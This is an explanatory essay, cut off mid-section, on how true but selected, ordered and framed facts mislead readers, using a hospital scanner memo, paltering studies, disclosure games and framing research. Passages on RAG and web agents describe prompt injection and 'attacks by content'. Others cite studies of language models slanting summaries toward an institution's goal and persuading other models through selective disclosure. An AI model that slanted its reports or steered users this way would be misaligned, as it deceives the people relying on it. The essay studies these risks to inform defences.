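# How selection, omission, ordering and framing in neutral factual text can steer a language model

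## What is left of a persuasive text when its evaluative words are removed

A text can lead its reader to a conclusion without a false statement or a word of praise or blame. The writer chooses which facts to include and omit, what order to put them in and how to describe each one, and relies on connections the reader will make unprompted. For decades, psychologists and communication researchers have studied how these choices affect people. The choices now also matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, because these models often answer questions from documents that outsiders wrote. Some safeguards for these models detect the attitude a document expresses or the side it takes, and it is not obvious what they can do about text that expresses no attitude.

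### A memo about a scanner

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy a scanner that screens patients for an eye disease. Its staff have ten findings, all of them true.

| For the purchase | Against the purchase |
|---|---|
| In a trial of 2,000 patients, the scanner detected 90% of cases. | In the same trial, the hospital's present examination detected 92% of cases. |
| A scan takes 4 minutes; the present examination takes 20. | Of every ten patients the scanner flagged, six did not have the disease. |
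| Nurses can run the scanner after one day of training. | The scanner costs $400,000, plus $60,000 a year for maintenance. |
| Three nearby hospitals have bought the scanner. | The manufacturer paid for the trial. |
| At Northfield, one of the three, late diagnoses fell by a fifth in the year after the purchase. | Late diagnoses fell by a fifth in the same year at nearby hospitals without the scanner. |

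An enthusiast in the eye department writes this memo to the board:

> The new scanner is a remarkable advance. In a trial of 2,000 patients it caught an impressive 90% of cases. A scan takes a mere 4 minutes, while the outdated examination drags on for 20, and nurses master the scanner after just one day of training. Three forward-looking hospitals nearby have bought it. Northfield was one of them, and late diagnoses there plunged by a fifth in the following year. The price is a modest $400,000, plus $60,000 a year for maintenance. We cannot afford to wait.

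An editor then takes out all the evaluative language, meaning the words that express approval, disapproval, emotion or urgency. What remains is in neutral register, which is plain declarative prose without such words:

> In a trial of 2,000 patients, the scanner detected 90% of cases. A scan takes 4 minutes, compared with 20 for the current examination. Nurses can run the scanner after one day of training. Three nearby hospitals have bought it. At one of them, Northfield, late diagnoses fell by a fifth in the following year. The scanner costs $400,000, plus $60,000 a year for maintenance.

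A board member who knew nothing else about the scanner would probably still vote to buy it. The text contains all five favourable findings and one unfavourable finding, the price, which comes last.

The edited memo uses five separate means of persuasion. Selection is the choice of which true facts to include, and in what proportion. If the writer replaced the sentences on training and nearby hospitals with the ones on false alarms and who paid for the trial, the memo would contain three facts for the scanner and three against it. Omission is leaving out a particular fact that would change the conclusion. The memo leaves out the present examination's figure of 92%, which would make the scanner's 90% a reason to keep that examination.

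Ordering is the sequence in which the same facts appear. If the price were in the first sentence, the board would read about every benefit with $400,000 already in mind. Framing is the choice of how to describe a fact or which aspect of it to stress. For example, "detected 90% of cases" could just as truthfully be written as "missed one case in ten". The fifth means is the inferred connection, a link that readers supply between adjacent statements. Most readers will credit the scanner with the fall in late diagnoses at Northfield, although this is never stated. Adding that late diagnoses fell equally at hospitals without the scanner would undo that inference.

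Real news writing shows a similar pattern. In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) had annotators mark every passage likely to sway a reader's feeling towards a main figure in 300 American news articles, covering 100 events, from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. They separated lexical bias, which an editor can remove by changing the wording but not the meaning, from informational bias, which lies in tangential, speculative or background content. Of the 1,727 marked passages, 72.3% were informational and 27.7% lexical.

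So an editor who replaced every loaded word would leave most of the marked passages in place. The figure probably overstates how much would remain after thorough editing, since nearly half of the informational passages were inside quotations, and the people quoted often use loaded words themselves. It also counts passages without measuring their effect on readers. Annotators working alone agreed only weakly on where the passages were.

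### Tone, stance and slant

This section distinguishes between tone, stance and slant, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Tone is the attitude a text's wording conveys, apart from the facts the text reports. Stance is the side of a question that a text supports, whether the author states that position or only argues for it. Slant is the direction in which the content pushes a reader, whatever the tone.

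Researchers who build software to classify texts distinguish sentiment from stance. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence. The sentence "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses positive sentiment but a stance against Trump. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, "The policy is harsh but necessary", which expresses negative sentiment but supports the policy.

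Slant can vary independently of tone and stance. Suppose a memo opens with "It is a disgrace that this board has dithered for a year" and then sets out all ten findings, pro and con in turn. Its tone is angry, but its content favours neither side of the decision on the scanner. If the same ten findings appeared in calm prose, with a last line in which the eye department recommends the purchase, the memo would state its stance openly but have hardly any slant in its evidence. The enthusiast's edited memo, by contrast, expresses no attitude and makes no recommendation, but is heavily slanted towards buying.

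Neutral register is also harder to reach than the editing exercise suggests. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and catalogues the linguistic signals of ideological bias. Besides evaluative adjectives and intensifiers such as "fantastic", these include verbs such as "reveal", which presuppose that what follows is true, constructions that hide the agent ("mistakes were made"), and implied blame. An editor looking only for adjectives would miss "revealed" in "the trial revealed that the scanner detects 90% of cases".

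### How such text reaches a language model

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the system first searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question, then places the best matches in the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. This keeps answers current and lets users trace them to a source, but it also makes them depend on what the search returned. Retrieval methods rank documents by relevance and don't control which side of a dispute the top documents are on. Yang and colleagues point out that the more faithfully a model follows its material, the more likely its answer is to take on the material's stance.

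If the edited memo is in the hospital's document store and an administrator asks the hospital's AI assistant whether to buy the scanner, the search will return the memo because it is on topic. Unless the search also returns a document with the missing findings, the model has only five benefits and a price to work from, and a faithful answer will contain only those. An administrator who checked each statement in the answer against its source would find no errors.

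Other systems take in outside text differently. A summariser receives a document from the user and often has nothing to compare it with. A web agent, a model that browses and acts on a user's behalf, chooses its own pages and may spend money based on what it reads. Security work on such agents has concentrated on hidden commands, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer funds. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that the command is unnecessary and calls the information-only version an attack by content. Researchers now study it as a threat in its own right. If an agent is looking for cheap flights, the words "airline tickets are 10% cheaper here" are enough to send it to the seller's site, because the user has already asked it to find a low price. Schlichtkrull's main concern is with sellers who lie, but a page on which every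 statement is true can steer an agent in the same way.

A language model may also write the slanted document. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the hospital case. Each of its 160 scenarios supplied six facts, three favourable to some decision and three adverse. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once under a neutral prompt and once in the role of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. In the configuration with the largest shift, the summaries lost about one adverse fact per eleven scenarios, relative to favourable ones.

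Order and wording changed much more. Under the goal, the share of fact pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Wording shifted towards the goal in all twelve configurations, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's examples of such wording include "just $8,900" for a cost of $8,900. A filter for evaluative words could remove that "just", but it would not change the order of the facts.

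### Misleading with true statements

Psychologists call the deliberate human version paltering, which is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying and passive omission with the example of a used car that has twice failed to start. If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, a seller who answers "This car has never had problems" is lying. A seller who answers that the car drives smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit is paltering. In passive omission, the buyer remarks that the car seems to have had no mechanical trouble, and the seller doesn't correct them. Paltering actively shapes belief, as lying does, but with true statements.

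Their central experiment tested how well paltering works face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of a plot of land and negotiated with a trained actor playing the buyer. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial use, which the buyer secretly planned. The owners knew that the buyer's firm built housing and asked whether the plan was commercial. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered by replying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

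Afterwards, 92% of the owners who heard the truth believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The lowest price the owners would accept averaged $53.64 million after the truth, $46.46 million after the palter and $45.23 million after the lie, and again the last two did not differ significantly. The palter, one accurate sentence with no evaluative words, lowered this price by about $7 million compared with the truth. Before the owners learned the facts, they trusted the buyers who paltered as much as the honest ones.

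People also seem to feel less guilty about paltering than about lying. In an online study with 550 participants, 71% chose to mislead a car buyer when the misleading option was a palter, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie offered better odds of a sale. When the owners in the land experiment learned of the commercial plan, they rated the palterers' honesty at 2.98 out of 7, not reliably higher than the liars' 2.32. In an online negotiation with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit on the deals they closed than buyers told to be honest, but 15% of their negotiations collapsed, compared with 2% for the honest buyers. When the collapsed negotiations were included, the two groups earned about the same.

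Other researchers have challenged the data in several other papers by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote this one. Her four collaborators on this paper recorded who gathered its data on Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49*. Three report that Gino took part in data collection only for a survey of 184 executives, in which 52% admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations; the fourth did not know. The survey therefore warrants caution, but the experiments described above do not depend on it.

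The communication researcher Steven McCornack arrived at a broader scheme in 1992. McCornack had asked students what they would say in situations that tempt people to lie, and found that their answers would not sort into truths and lies. His information manipulation theory starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to give enough information, to give true information, to keep to the point and to be clear. A speaker misleads by secretly breaking any of these expectations, which yields four ways of doing it:

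- Quantity: holding back relevant information, as when the memo leaves out the 92%.
- Quality: giving false information, such as a detection rate of 97% for the scanner.
- Relation: answering off the point, for example meeting a question about accuracy with the one day of training.
- Manner: being vague, as in "some patients will need a second appointment" when six in ten of the flagged patients are healthy.

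Only the second requires a falsehood. *Information Manipulation Theory 2* (McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) later rebuilt the scheme as a set of testable propositions about how people produce deceptive talk. In the first formal test of that version, Morrison and colleagues found that falsehoods were more frequent than vagueness in deceptive messages, and vagueness was more frequent than irrelevance. People who deceive therefore say false things quite often. The ranking did not include Quantity, which the theory's proponents consider the most common of the four.

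The scheme fits the hospital memo only in part. Selection and omission fall under Quantity, and some framing falls under Manner, but ordering has no obvious place. Scott Jacobs and colleagues objected in 1996 that the theory also failed to account for false implications, which the Northfield sentence and the reply about residential property depend on. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabrication and omission from "pragmatic distortion", which covers technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Of the 50 tests of language-model deception surveyed in the paper, all covered fabrication, nine covered omission and three touched on pragmatic distortion.

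### What a stance-based defence has to work with

A stance-based defence flags, rewrites, discounts or balances documents according to the tone or stance it detects in them. Some soften or reject emotional wording. Others, such as Yang and colleagues' filter, sort retrieved documents into supporting, opposing and neutral and give the model a fixed number of each.

Both detectors would pick up plenty in the enthusiast's first memo. In the edited memo, the tone detector would find nothing, but the stance detector's result is less clear. A good classifier might mark the memo as supporting the purchase, because five benefits and a price look rather like an argument. But the memo contains no recommendation, so a classifier that relied on expressed attitude would mark it neutral, and the balancing step would then pass it to the model as the impartial document of the set. How much slant can such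 a defence detect in a text that shows no attitude?

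## Why a reader of true statements can reach a false conclusion

Every sentence in the edited hospital memo is true, but a board member could believe each one, reason from it correctly and still end up far too confident in the scanner. Elementary probability gives a way to measure this overconfidence.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a board member starts out thinking that the scanner is as likely to be worth buying as not. In odds, that is 1 to 1. These are the prior odds, the odds before any evidence. Each finding then changes them by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of obtaining that finding if the scanner is worth buying, divided by the probability of obtaining it if the scanner is not. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the evidence:

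posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of finding 1 × likelihood ratio of finding 2 × …

Suppose each favourable finding has a ratio of 2, doubling the odds, and each adverse finding has a ratio of ½, halving them. The full table has five of each, which cancel, so a reader who starts at even odds and reads all ten stays there. The edited memo has five favourable findings and one adverse finding, the price, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A more restrained memo, with four favourable findings and one adverse, still gives 8 to 1, or 89%.

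Real findings differ in weight, and multiplying their ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that a reader who already knew whether the scanner was worth buying could not use one finding to predict another. The two detection rates in the table are not independent in this sense, and neither are the two findings on late diagnoses. In each pair, the adverse finding also changes how much weight the favourable one deserves, so omitting it distorts the result by more than one missing halving.

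The 89% figure would be right if someone had drawn the five findings at random, but it is wrong if the enthusiast picked them. In that case, the board member also knows that the enthusiast chose these five, so the relevant ratio is for the whole memo. It is the probability that the enthusiast would send such a memo if the scanner were worth buying, divided by the probability that the enthusiast would send one if it were not. If the enthusiast would present four advantages and one drawback in either case, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the board member should stay at 50%.

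How close a real case comes to this depends on how much material the writer had to choose from. Suppose each finding has a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the scanner is good and a one-in-three chance if it is bad, which gives the same ratios of 2 and ½. The enthusiast sends four favourable findings and one adverse whenever the file contains them. With ten findings in the file, the enthusiast could send that memo for about 96% of good scanners and 44% of bad ones. The memo then multiplies the odds that the scanner is good by 2.2, and the reader should be 69% confident that it is. With thirty findings, the figure for bad scanners rises above 99%, and the memo is almost no evidence that the scanner is good.

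The same five sentences can therefore justify a probability of 89%, 69% or 50%, depending on how someone chose them. Evidential support, meaning what a set of statements establishes rather than what it makes a reader believe, depends on both the statements and how they were selected. A reader who treats chosen facts as if they were selected at random can reach a false conclusion even when every sentence is true.

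### When silence counts as bad news

A suspicious reader can defend against selection by assuming that anything missing was left out for a reason. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, this suspicion makes selection pointless. The standard sources are Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, who credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

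Suppose a manufacturer knows its scanner's true detection rate, and buyers consider 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally likely. The manufacturer may publish the rate or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one.

1. If manufacturers stayed silent whatever their rate, buyers would assume the average, 75%. A manufacturer with 90% would do better by publishing, so it publishes.
2. Silence now means 60%, 70% or 80%, which averages 70%. A manufacturer with 80% therefore publishes too.
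3. Silence now means 60% or 70%, which averages 65%, so a manufacturer with 70% publishes.
4. Only the worst manufacturer is left, and buyers who meet silence assume 60%. Silence hides nothing.

Milgrom's proof is shorter and covers a seller with any number of facts. A seller can always reveal everything, so whatever the seller reports instead must leave the buyer at least as keen as full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate of quality is therefore never lower than the full data would justify. A buyer who understands the seller's motives is also right on average, so the estimate can never be too high either, because no low estimates would offset the high ones. The buyer ends up with the same estimate as someone who had seen all the data.

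The argument needs several premises:

- The seller can withhold facts but cannot misreport them. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws as possible reasons for this.
- The buyer can detect that something is missing. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Reporting costs nothing, and the buyer can take in as much as the seller reports.
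- The buyer knows what the seller wants, which in the model is to sell as much as possible.
- The buyer actually draws the sceptical conclusion and acts on it.

The hospital memo meets the first premise and perhaps the fourth. It fails the second, because the board does not know which findings exist. If the memo gives no figure for false alarms, the trial may not have measured them, or the writer may have left the figure out. A seller with bad news can exploit this doubt by staying silent and passing for a seller with no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* lists six models based on that possibility, starting with Dye's in 1985. Milgrom had noted the same gap but did not explore it.

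The third premise fails whenever a document has a length limit, a case Milgrom did work out. If the buyer can absorb only some of the facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones that fit. A buyer who expects this assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one in the report. The buyer then gets less detail but does not form a false belief, having already allowed for the selection. Whether a short, one-sided memo misleads therefore depends on the last premise, which concerns how people actually reason.

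### Readers who take the sample at face value

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple sender-receiver game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld. The senders seem to have anticipated this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

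Receivers in such a game have to guess the sender's strategy, so they might have guessed wrong. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ruled out this explanation by telling participants exactly how a computer would select their information. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if it needed them to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

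In one round, the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But two numbers are missing, and under the rule both must be below 100, so the best guess for each is 70, which lowers the estimate to 110. A control group of 38 people received the same information with the two missing numbers shown as 70s, and their median estimate was 110. Among the 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers, the median was 120.

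Enke put the answers from all eight rounds on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the estimate of someone who ignores the missing numbers. The main group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Its members also had lower expected earnings from the estimates, €6.33 compared with €10.32 in the control group. When Enke combined the main group with two variants of it, 60% of the participants were best described as making either the full correction for the missing numbers or none, so the average of about half does not mean that most people made half the correction.

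Participants in Enke's experiments seem to have neglected the unseen numbers mostly because those numbers didn't come to mind. When Enke put a reminder of them on the decision screen, neglect fell by about half. In another comparison, harder sums increased neglect, although the missing numbers were just as easy to infer. Many participants also averaged only the visible numbers when the computer had hidden the others at random, so difficulty reasoning about biased selection doesn't fully explain the neglect.

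Whether experience helps is less clear. Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism specifically when receivers lacked repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn. But Enke gave one group feedback on six practice rounds, including the true average and the resulting payment, and found no reduction in neglect. Both experiments were also much simpler than a memo. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers and could count how many were missing. A board member doesn't know how many facts a memo leaves out, so there is little reason to expect boards to do better.

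### Persuading a reader who makes no mistake

Better reasoning would protect readers from the errors in these experiments, but not from all influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a writer can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows the writer's aim, by choosing in advance what information will be available to report.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The law then requires the prosecutor to report the full result, whatever it is.

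Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge, who knows all this, calculates that a defendant with an incriminating result has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

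The judge reasons correctly about the probabilities. Guilt has a probability of 50% after an incriminating result and 0% after a clearing one. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average to the judge's starting estimate of 30%. Bayes' rule requires only that the average match that estimate, so the prosecutor can choose how far each result moves the judge's belief from it. But the investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, and with the investigation the judge also gets 70 right, by correctly convicting 30 defendants and correctly acquitting 40.

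The method works because the judge's decision has a threshold. A result that points to innocence does not hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, while a result that raises the probability of guilt to just 50% wins the case. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain whenever the reader is not already inclined to do what the persuader wants and a slight change of belief would not alter the reader's decision. They also apply the model to studies that a lobbying group might fund to influence a politician. The manufacturer in the hospital example paid for the trial of its own scanner, so it may have had the same opportunity.

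In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built games of this kind from four collections of human debates and persuasive arguments. One language model tried to persuade another, the receiver, of a claim by choosing what to reveal. Stronger persuaders such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the receiver's position substantially more, and partial disclosure often worked better than revealing everything or nothing. After training by trial and error against a receiver, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded about as well as much larger ones. Because the persuaders wrote free prose, these shifts reflect both what they disclosed and how they argued. The main comparison used only one receiver, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a stronger model might shift less.

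### Framing and evidence together

Wording plays no part in the prosecutor's case. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to include it. The paper defines a framing as a message that the persuader fixes before learning the facts of the particular case, such as one slogan for a whole range of clothes. The slogan is the same for good and bad products, so it carries no information about any one of them, but it may still change a customer's initial belief. The customer then updates that belief by Bayes' rule on seeing a signal, such as a discount that varies with quality.

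A variant of the prosecutor's case shows how much a small change in the starting belief can matter. Suppose an investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's description reverses the two groups, but its figures fit this version.) A judge who convicts at 50% and starts at 33% reaches only 49.6% after an incriminating result, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's choice of words raises the starting belief by a third of a percentage point, to one third, the same result brings the judge to exactly 50%. The judge then convicts whenever the investigation points to guilt, which happens in about two-thirds of all cases.

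Dütting and colleagues prove that when the persuader can change the framing but not the signals, the persuader's payoff has such a jump for practically every set of preferences, as long as some signal can occur whatever the truth is. This is an opportunity for the persuader but also a risk, because a tiny misjudgement of how the wording will affect the reader can lose everything. They also prove that no efficient general method can find even a close approximation to the best framing unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

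Both problems ease when the persuader chooses the evidence as well as its wording. The best achievable payoff then changes smoothly with the reader's starting belief, so a small error in estimating that belief reduces the payoff only slightly. The persuader can also approximate the best combination of evidence and wording in far less time than an exhaustive search would take.

These theorems are about a mathematical model, and they assume that the persuader can predict fairly accurately how wording affects belief. To make such predictions, the authors asked language models to estimate how readers would react to advertising slogans, and they describe their tests of these estimates as preliminary.

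### When selection is legitimate

Every summary leaves things out. A board that asked the eye department for one page would not want thirty findings, so a writer does nothing wrong merely by omitting some. It is surprisingly hard to say what the writer of a misleading summary has done wrong.

The most obvious rule, that writers should report everything they found, is too strict for ordinary summaries and too lenient for anyone who controls the research. The enthusiast breaks it, but so does everyone who writes an abstract. The prosecutor follows it fully, but had already steered the reader by choosing an investigation that would incriminate three in seven innocent people. A manufacturer could do something similar by running a trial that never counts false alarms and then publishing every result.

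Letting writers select facts as they like, provided they declare how they did it, works only if readers use the declaration. It works well enough for a defence lawyer's closing speech, because everyone in court knows which side the lawyer is on and the prosecution also speaks. But many of Enke's participants still averaged what they could see, even though they had the selection rule in front of them and had answered questions on it. A line at the foot of the memo reading "prepared by the eye department in support of the purchase" would give the board reason to discount it, but many members probably wouldn't discount it enough. In Enke's study, a reminder at the point of decision removed about half of the neglect, which suggests that such a notice would help more there than in a footer.

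A better rule is that a selection is acceptable if it leads the reader to roughly the conclusion that the full file would support. The enthusiast's memo fails because it gives odds of 16 to 1 where the file gives even odds. The rule also works when the evidence is lopsided. If nine findings favoured the scanner and one opposed it, the full file would give 256 to 1, but a summary with one finding from each side would look fair and leave the reader at even odds. A selection can also mislead when its proportions are right. A memo with three findings on each side could still give the scanner's 90% and leave out the 92%, in which case one of its three favourable findings would not really be favourable.

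Whether a selection passes this rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A manager planning nurses' shifts may need only the length of a scan and the day of training, so a memo with just those two facts is a good one for that purpose. The same memo is badly slanted if it later ends up in the board's papers. Tailoring facts to the reader can serve the reader even when the writer has something to sell. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* models firms and political campaigners who choose what to disclose according to the preferences of each consumer or voter, and shows that both sides can benefit.

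Sincere disagreement is harder to deal with. An enthusiast who considers false alarms trivial will leave them out and believe that the memo reflects the file. To dispute that, someone has to weigh the findings, and the two camps may disagree about the weights. The rule is easiest to defend when one finding changes the meaning of another, as the 92% does, because people who disagree about the scanner can still agree that the 90% means little without it. But whoever applies the rule needs the file. A board member with only the memo has six of the ten findings and cannot tell from them whether the other four would change the decision.

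## Framing effects in people

Even a board member with the hospital's whole file would read each finding in words that someone chose, such as "detected 90% of cases" rather than "missed one case in ten". Psychologists call the effect of this choice on the reader a framing effect. They also use the term when one article about the scanner focuses on waiting times, another focuses on the hospital's budget, and their readers form different opinions.

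Equivalence framing describes the same fact in two logically equivalent ways. Emphasis framing makes one aspect of an issue more prominent than others, and the two versions may contain quite different facts. Researchers often conflate the two kinds of framing. Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, quotes several competing definitions of a frame, including one by the sociologist Todd Gitlin that covers selection, emphasis and presentation. Equivalence framing gives a much cleaner test of wording because the stated facts stay the same.

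### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on equivalence framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia a short questionnaire in class. The questionnaire asked them to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

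| Version | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose this | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will: 78% |

The two sure options are equivalent, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and so are the two risky options. Yet 72% of respondents chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

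A person who judged each program only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities could not change preference in this way. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Readers of the "saved" version tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while readers of the "die" version tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

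The theory's value function, which converts gains and losses into subjective value, is S-shaped. It is concave above the reference point, so each further gain adds less value than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. The function is convex below the reference point, so each further loss hurts less than the one before. It is also steeper for losses than for gains.

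A square root function has roughly the right shape and shows how the reversal happens. Let the value of saving *n* people be √*n* and the value of losing *n* people be −√*n*.

- In the "saved" version, the sure option is worth √200, or 14.1. The gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so the sure option wins.
- In the "die" version, the sure option is worth −√400, or −20. The gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or −16.3, so the gamble wins.

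Loss aversion, the extra steepness for losses and the most famous part of the theory, does not contribute to this result, because doubling both figures in the "die" version would leave the gamble ahead. Another part of the theory does contribute, which is that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should. This makes a sure gain look better than a likely one and a sure loss look worse.

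The same paper shows that dividing a decision into parts can also change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Both of these preferred options were chosen by 73% of people, and together they amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all chose the better one.

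### Three kinds of equivalence framing

Later experiments varied so much that researchers had trouble comparing them. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorted them into three types that most reviews still use.

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing. People choose between a sure thing and a gamble, and the experimenter describes both in terms of gains or both in terms of losses.

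Attribute framing presents one feature of something as either a favourable or an unfavourable proportion. People who read that ground beef was "75% lean" rated it as less greasy and better tasting than people who read that it was "25% fat", and the difference persisted when they tasted it afterwards. People are also more likely to accept a medical treatment when told that its survival rate is 80% than when told that its mortality rate is 20%.

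In goal framing, a message encourages people to do something by describing either the benefits of doing it or the drawbacks of not doing it. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a leaflet on breast self-examination that Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken gave to college women. One version said that women who examine themselves have an increased chance of finding a tumour while it is treatable, and the other said that women who do not have a decreased chance. Women who read the second version had stronger intentions to examine themselves, and four months later they had done so more often.

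### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. In a choice between two options, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to roughly 60% of one group and 40% of the other choosing a given option.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) pooled 51 studies with nearly 13,500 participants and covered all three types of framing. Flusberg and colleagues report later estimates for each type, from Steiger and Kühberger for risky choices, Freling and colleagues for attributes, and O'Keefe and Jensen for health messages. Some of these estimates were correlations, which the table converts to *d*.

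| Type | Piñon and Gambara | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | 0.44 | 0.52 (Steiger and Kühberger) |
| Attribute framing | 0.26 | About 0.5 for attitudes and 0.4 for behaviour (Freling and colleagues) |
| Goal framing | 0.44 | Below 0.1 for health messages (O'Keefe and Jensen) |

Risky-choice and attribute framing therefore have moderate effects that have held up in later work, but the effects of goal framing mostly have not held up, at least in health. O'Keefe and Jensen found that messages about losses were very slightly better at getting people to look for disease. The difference was statistically significant only for breast cancer, so the leaflet on self-examination is one of the more favourable cases for goal framing. Messages about benefits were very slightly better at getting people to prevent disease, but this advantage came entirely from dental hygiene.

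Even the moderate figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments (49,564 participants) that compared positive and negative wordings of moral questions. It found an average effect of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published the Many Labs project, which gave the disease problem and other classic questions to 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. The framing effect appeared again, with a *d* of about 0.6, smaller than the original experiment's *d* of above 1. The reversal in the original experiment is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

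An imbalance in the wording may also cause part of the effect. In the standard problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400 and "400 people will die" leaves out the other 200, while each gamble states both possible results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 versions of the problem on samples of 906 and 521 people, pairing nine descriptions from the gain frame with nine from the loss frame. Whether a description was positive or negative explained much of the variation in people's choices, which prospect theory does not predict. A considerable framing effect remained in the balanced design.

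David Mandel proposed another explanation, which also depends on what the standard wording leaves unstated. People often hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading the two sure options differ, and the second is worse. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the framing effect disappeared, but later experiments by others have produced conflicting results.

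### What a choice of words gives away

Many psychologists have taken framing effects as proof of irrationality, on the principle that two descriptions of the same fact should lead to the same decision. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson challenged this in 2003. McKenzie and Shlomi Sher then developed the objection into a general argument they call information leakage.

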